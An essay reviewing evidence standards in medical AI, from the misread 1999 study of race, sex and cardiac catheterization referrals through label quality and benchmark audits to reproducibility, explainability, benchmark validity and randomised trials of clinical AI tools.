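The experiment, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues' *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (1999), used actors instead of medical files. The researchers recruited 720 doctors at two national meetings and showed each a video of a patient describing chest pain, along with test results. Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race, sex and age (55 or 70). They wore the same gowns and read from the same scripts. Combining the eight patients with two levels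 of risk, three types of pain and three stress-test results gave 144 possible cases, and the researchers assigned each doctor one at random.

The doctors referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients. The paper summarised this as an odds ratio of 0.6. The odds of referral are the number of patients referred divided by the number not referred, about 9.6 for White patients and 5.5 for Black patients. Newspapers took the odds ratio to mean that Black patients were 40% less likely to get a referral. But the referral rate for Black patients was 0.93 times the rate for White patients, or 7% lower.

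Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch pointed this out in the same journal that July. They also showed that the difference came entirely from Black women, according to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999). Doctors referred 78% of Black women, compared with 91% of White men, White women and Black men. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch also objected to the assumption that catheterization is always the best care. Assuming this is the same mistake as treating doctors' actions as correct labels. According to California Healthline's *Minority Health*, the original authors accepted that odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and the journal's editors wrote that the evidence of racism and sexism in the study "was overstated".

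So "much less likely" is wrong for Black patients in general, and Ghassemi and Nsoesie repeated it more than 20 years after the correction. The phrase is easier to defend for Black women, whom the doctors were more than twice as likely not to refer (22% compared with 9%). But all 180 doctors who saw a Black woman saw one of the same two actors, so something about those two people could have contributed to the difference. Schulman and colleagues did ask the doctors to rate the patients' personalities, and adjusting for the ratings didn't change the main results.

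The reanalysis also doesn't show that doctors treated Black men equally. The experiment was too small to support much of a conclusion about Black men. The 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 2.1, and the low end corresponds to a referral rate of roughly 83%. The test for whether race and sex had a combined effect gave a *p*-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

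The argument about models mostly doesn't depend on this study. The evidence on oximeters comes from measuring devices, the evidence on cost from a working algorithm, and the evidence on treatment decisions from real patients. KFF Health News' *Doctors' Race Unrelated to Disparities in Cardiac Care, NEJM Study Finds* describes an analysis of 35,676 White and 4,039 Black Medicare patients who had heart attacks in 1994 and 1995. Black patients were less likely to have catheterization, whatever the race of their doctor. Records like these can't show whether the cause was prejudice, insurance, the choice of hospital or the patients' own wishes. A model trained to predict catheterization will learn the gap regardless of its cause.

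The remedy depends on the cause. If doctors' unconscious bias produces the gap, training doctors might narrow it, but if Black patients more often go to hospitals that don't offer the procedure, training won't help much. The early evidence for unconscious bias was thin. Penn LDI's *1999 NEJM Article on Physician Racial, Gender Bias Stirs Controversy* recounts how the experiment helped bring about *Unequal Treatment*, a report on health disparities that Congress funded. David Williams, a Harvard researcher whom Ghassemi and Nsoesie cite, later told Washington Monthly that the report's conclusion about unconscious discrimination had rested on "circumstantial evidence". According to the magazine, that changed in 2007 with an experiment on hospital residents.

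The recommendations are therefore not equally well supported. The case for audits and better labels is strong, because Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm, found the faulty label and helped to replace it. For anti-racist training, the article refers readers to suggestions for bringing such practices into medicine but gives no evidence that training changes the models developers build. Studying the history of medicine could still help a developer guess where a label might be wrong, but an audit would have to confirm the guess.

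### Labels made for training and testing

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by paying people to label data specifically for a model, but the wording of the question then matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), which Ghassemi co-authored, compared two ways of asking. Some annotators answered factual questions about an object, and others judged whether it broke a rule that depended on those facts. The second group's judgements differed from the labels produced by applying the rule to the first group's answers. Models trained on the factual labels made significantly different judgements from models trained on the second group's labels, and the choice of question could affect performance more than the size of the dataset did.

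The experiment used everyday rules, such as a dress code, and no medical data. A similar gap is plausible in medicine, for instance between asking whether a patient has certain symptoms and asking whether the patient needs to be in hospital, but the experiment can't show how large it would be.

Language models now produce labels too. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2026), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues describe their 2025 audit of MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from a patient description. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract facts from each description and scripts to calculate the answer. For the audit, five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculated each answer without seeing the original, and the researchers generally kept a new answer only if at least four copies agreed. They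 concluded that at least 27.3% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or had no answer. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and one of the scripts counted part of a coma score twice.

Three doctors then worked out the answers for 50 of the cases where the old and new labels disagreed most, with only one doctor reviewing each case. Their answers matched the new labels in 74% of cases and the original labels in 20%. Because the sample was chosen for disagreement, neither figure describes the whole benchmark. Voting among the five copies removes random errors, but all five shared one underlying model, so if it misapplied a scoring rule, they would probably all make the same mistake and voting would not correct it.

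Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small language model, one on the original labels and one on the new ones, to find out whether the errors were harmless noise or pushed the model in a particular direction. On the 50 cases, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%. The gap shows that the errors weren't harmless, but random errors can also slow a model's learning, so it doesn't show whether these pushed the model in a particular direction. The script that double-counted is better evidence of a systematic error, because it would make the same mistake every time.

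Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, want medical AI to rely less on labels of this kind. They argue that developers mostly train and test models on human opinions, published papers and clinical guidelines, and should instead use records of which treatments patients received and what happened to them. A model trained only to agree with experts can't easily become better than they are, and a test based on expert opinion wouldn't show it if it did. Among the general-purpose medical models Kaul and Khurshid surveyed, only fairly small ones trained solely on health records had learned from such outcomes.

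This would address the weakness of using doctors' actions as labels, because the label would be whether the patient recovered rather than what the doctor prescribed. But recorded outcomes still depend on who got which treatment. The asthmatic patients with pneumonia did survive more often, and a model trained on their outcomes would still need to account for the treatment they received. Kaul and Khurshid also recommend data from randomised experiments, which avoid this problem but are scarce. The AMIA review cites estimates that only 10% to 20% of treatments are backed by a randomised trial.

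## Testing whether results hold up and whether models help patients

Even with good labels, researchers have to decide what to compare a model with. In the AMIA review, Ghassemi and colleagues say this depends on the model's purpose. If a model automates something clinicians already do, such as finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, researchers can measure it against existing standards. If it supports a clinician's decision, they should measure whether outcomes improve when the clinician uses it, rather than compare its performance with the clinician's. Other models would give the health system a new ability. For example, one model identified victims of domestic abuse from patterns in their records, up to 30 months before the health system did. Ghassemi and colleagues would judge such models by their innovation and clinical value, which are rather vague criteria.

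The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the same software can serve several purposes. A retina model is automation if it replaces a specialist's reading, but decision support if it only gives the specialist a second opinion. The specialist may then ignore good advice or accept bad advice, so the model's accuracy no longer determines whether patients benefit.

### Getting the same result again

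In the *JAMA* viewpoint article *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020) distinguish reproducing a study from replicating it. A study is reproducible if another group can get the same result from the original data and code. It is replicable if another group collects new data, repeats the analysis and reaches the same conclusion. A reproducible study can still be wrong, since rerunning a flawed analysis gives the same flawed answer.

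McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, a team that also included Ghassemi, use three categories instead of two:

- *Technical reproducibility*: the same code and data give exactly the same numbers.
- *Statistical reproducibility*: the result holds, within the expected variation, when researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as which patients happen to fall in the training set.
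- *Conceptual reproducibility*: the result holds in new conditions that fit the study's description of its claim, such as another hospital. This corresponds to replication in the *JAMA* article and is closely related to external validity.

An example in the *JAMA* article shows why statistical reproducibility needs its own category. Training a neural network involves random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting value called the random seed. Beam and colleagues cite a study in which changing the seed alone could make a model look up to twice as good. Publishing the seed makes the result technically reproducible, because anyone who runs the code will get the same number. But that number could be the best of 20 attempts, and others could discover this only by running the code with different seeds. The study concerned reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and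 error and results are unusually erratic, so the effect on a typical hospital model is probably much smaller.

Conceptual reproducibility depends on exactly what a study claims. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its early sepsis model, but an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. The article treats this as a failure of external validity. But slides from Singh's talk *why health ai implementations fail* (2024) show that the vendor got 0.88 on the evaluators' data. A difference between hospitals can't explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.63. The definition of success explains at least part of it, since the evaluators' figure rose from 0.63 to 0.80 when they included predictions up to three hours after sepsis began.

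### Counting code and data

To find out how health research compared with other fields, McDermott and colleagues went through 511 papers from machine-learning conferences between 2017 and 2019. The table gives their approximate figures. (They plotted the two missing values on a chart without stating them.)

| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing | General machine learning |
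|---|---|---|---|---|
| used public data | 55% | over 90% | over 90% | 85% |
| released code | 21% | 39% | 48% | – |
| reported variance | 44% | 21% | 32% | 37% |
| used several datasets | 23% | 80% | 58% | – |

Health papers did better on only one measure, reporting how much their results varied. Perhaps this is because health datasets are often small and noisy, which makes it obvious that a single run is unreliable.

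These counts can't show whether any of the results were right. The team recorded whether code was available, but they point out that released code may not run or may leave out critical details. A paper can also report variance and still compare its method with a badly tuned baseline. Results on two datasets from similar teaching hospitals are weak evidence of how a model would perform at a rural clinic.

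A newer count suggests that the problem persists. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched 2,610 papers from 2018 to 2024 for the names of public datasets and links to code. They concluded that 74% of the papers used private data or didn't share code. This is probably an overestimate, because when they read 30 of the papers, half used public data, while the keyword search had found only a third. For code, both methods gave 23%. That is close to the 21% in the earlier study, but most of the newer papers came from journals, where researchers share code less often than at the specialist conferences, so the similar figures don't rule out a change.

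Wu and colleagues also doubt that every model needs conceptual reproducibility, since a model that works for only some patients can still be valuable to those patients. This is a fair objection to treating the number of datasets as a measure of quality. But a hospital that wants to use such a model still has to find out whether it works for its own patients.

### From explanations to validation

In the AMIA review, Ghassemi and colleagues also called for models that can justify their predictions, because clinicians have to defend unusual treatment decisions medically and legally. They doubted that highlighting the most important inputs would be enough. If a program highlights "The coffee is wonderful" in a café review, anyone can see why it predicted a good rating, but a highlighted pattern of blood results may mean nothing to a doctor. They suggested alternatives such as tracing a prediction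 back to the training patients who influenced it most.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that existing methods can't reliably explain a prediction about an individual patient. A heat map on a chest X-ray, for instance, shows which region influenced the prediction but not which feature of that region did. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to guess a reason that makes medical sense. Ghassemi and her coauthors recommended thorough validation instead, and saw explanation methods mainly as a way for developers to look for faults across many cases. This was a change of emphasis for Ghassemi and Beam, who had both worked on the review, although the review had already raised doubts about highlighting. *The medical algorithmic audit*, by Liu, Glocker and colleagues including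 Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, likewise lists the lack of reliable explanations among the reasons why models need active checks for errors.

An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports the 2021 argument. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from descriptions. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that a standard model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and showing the clinicians heat maps of what the model had relied on didn't significantly reduce that drop.

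The pneumonia project is a counterexample, at least if validation means testing on more records. The misleading asthma rule would have passed such a test at any hospital with the same admission practices, and the team noticed it only because they could read the model's rules. But those rules were the model itself, whereas a heat map is an explanation added afterwards, so the case mostly supports using readable models.

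### What a benchmark score can justify

In the position paper *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* (2026), Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, including Ghassemi, argue that exam questions and other benchmarks can't justify using a system on patients. They accept that benchmarks help researchers develop methods and pick out promising models. But they say a high score is neither sufficient nor necessary for a useful system, because many models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have clearly benefited patients. They call for more prospective studies, which set a plan first and then follow new patients, and for policies that reward developers for this kind of evidence.

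The paper's claim became more categorical during 2026. A June listing was titled *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, and its abstract said that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness. By August the title used the words "Cannot Establish", and the abstract said that benchmarks "fundamentally" cannot establish readiness. The new version is easier to defend in one respect, because a hospital might learn a lot about readiness from a benchmark without establishing it, and that would contradict only the June title.

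The argument also creates a problem for a use of benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues accept. If models with modest scores can help patients, a hospital that considers only the top scorers will sometimes discard the best option. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, makes the more cautious claim that benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches but can't identify good ones. That implies using benchmarks to set a low bar that many models pass, not to rank models.

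Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, are more optimistic about benchmarks. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Many medical benchmarks consist of questions from licensing exams, which examiners have refined over decades by observing how people perform. A student who passes has usually picked up other skills, such as talking to patients, but there is no good reason to assume the same of a language model. Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers can test this assumption with real clinical data. They tested several popular benchmarks this way and found significant gaps in validity.

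The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. If a benchmark's scores reliably predicted how well models handle real hospital cases, the June claim that benchmarks often give us very little information would not apply to it. But those cases would come from existing records, which have faulty labels and selective testing, and the benchmark still wouldn't show what happens to patients when a doctor reads the model's answer.

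Only 5% of the language model evaluations in one review used real patient data, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) says that benchmark designers have done little about contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. Better benchmarks could fix some of these problems. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) discuss systems that carry out several steps of a clinical task. They want tests of these systems to score the reasoning, the safety of each step and the use of resources, as well as the final answer.

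### When people use the models

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that even a well-designed benchmark would leave a gap, because benchmarks rely on unstated assumptions about users. Their main evidence is a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public read a description of a medical problem, then tried to name the condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some could consult a language model. Raman and colleagues reanalysed the data to see where accuracy in naming the condition was lost:

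| Who described the case | Format | Whose answer counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | One message | The model's | 95% |
| Participants | One message | The model's | 83% |
| Participants | Conversation | The model's | 64% |
| Participants | Conversation | The participant's | 34% |

The total gap is 61 percentage points. Raman and colleagues attribute 31 of these points, the fall from 95% to 64%, to "task assumptions", in this case that users write like doctors and put everything in one message. A benchmark built from real patients' conversations could remove this part of the gap. They attribute the other 30 points to "outcome assumptions", such as that people will adopt the model's answer. Testing these requires data on what people actually do.

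The even split is only a rough guide. The 30 points are what remained after the researchers accounted for the task assumptions, so they include anything else that went wrong. They also come from a single trial, and Raman and colleagues warn that the figures may not generalise. The trial's participants were acting out a scenario, so it was not an ordinary deployment. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written description contains, and has a stronger reason to pay attention to the answer.

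The 61-point gap also depends on the task. In choosing the right kind of care, arguably the more important decision, the model alone was right 56% of the time and participants using a model 44%, a gap of only 12 points. The benchmark result was already poor on this task, so it would have misled people less.

By the AMIA review's rule, researchers should judge decision support by comparing people who have it with people who don't. That comparison is a better measure than the gap of whether the models helped. Participants who used a model did no better than those who had none.

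Raman and colleagues discuss two other studies. Hager and colleagues took models that had done well on licensing exams and tested them on cases from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, where their performance dropped by up to 15%. Abaluck and colleagues studied health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with a model's help and rethought some of their diagnoses and test orders, but they were no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. Their opinion was a poor proxy for whether the model improved testing, so this study shows a problem with proxies more than with benchmarks.

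Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" stating the benchmark's assumptions, such as who wrote the questions and whether the model makes the final decision. A hospital would then check which assumptions hold locally, starting with cheap tests and running trials only for important assumptions that are still in doubt. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions. They agree with Zhang and colleagues that benchmarks are not enough, but their staged approach is more useful to a hospital because it indicates what to test next.

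### Trials of models that keep changing

In 2020, Beam and colleagues wrote that there was "scant evidence" of machine learning improving patient outcomes, and that there was probably no substitute for randomised trials. The evidence has grown since then, and much of it is favourable. Dalhousie University's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* summarises a 2024 review by Han and colleagues, in which 70 of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice had a positive result on their main measure. Most were single-centre trials, however, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures. Two large multi-hospital studies also found lower mortality with systems for detecting and treating pneumonia and worsening illness early.

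Language models have had favourable results too. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an assistant that checked their decisions. Doctors who reviewed the records judged that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that the assistant improved their health.

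Most products on the market have much less supporting evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death or readmission. These counts somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the search misses trials that don't name the product, and a device that only automates a measurement may not need a mortality trial. Under the AMIA review's rule, comparing such a device with existing standards could be enough.

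The strongest practical objection to trials is that they take too long. Bean and colleagues published their results in 2026, but the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, dated from 2024. DiMe's *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report* notes that many systems in the medical literature are no longer in use. A disappointing trial of an old model is weak evidence against a much better new one, which might ask about details a patient left out and explain its advice more clearly. If the new model works, patients also go without its benefits while they wait for a trial.

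Money is probably less of an obstacle. Beam and colleagues cited an estimate that reproducing one advanced language model from 2019 would cost $1 million to $3.2 million, and said that some large randomised trials cost a similar amount. Developers now spend far more than that on a new model.

Trials of older models also keep some value after newer models come out. Bean and colleagues partly measured how people describe symptoms and what they do with advice, and those habits change more slowly than software. Their trial shows that testing a model alone could miss the result that matters, though it can't show how well a 2026 model would do. New trials are most justified where mistakes are dangerous and the tool depends on how people respond to it. A program that drafts routine letters for a doctor to check needs less testing.

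Trials could also become faster. Angus (2025), reporting on a *JAMA* summit on AI, calls for a system that can produce rapid, robust and generalisable evidence about how these tools affect health. A hospital could randomise which clinicians or wards have access to a tool and keep the comparison running as the developer updates it. The hospital would learn whether having the tool helps its patients, but it would need many more patients to tell which version was responsible for any benefit.
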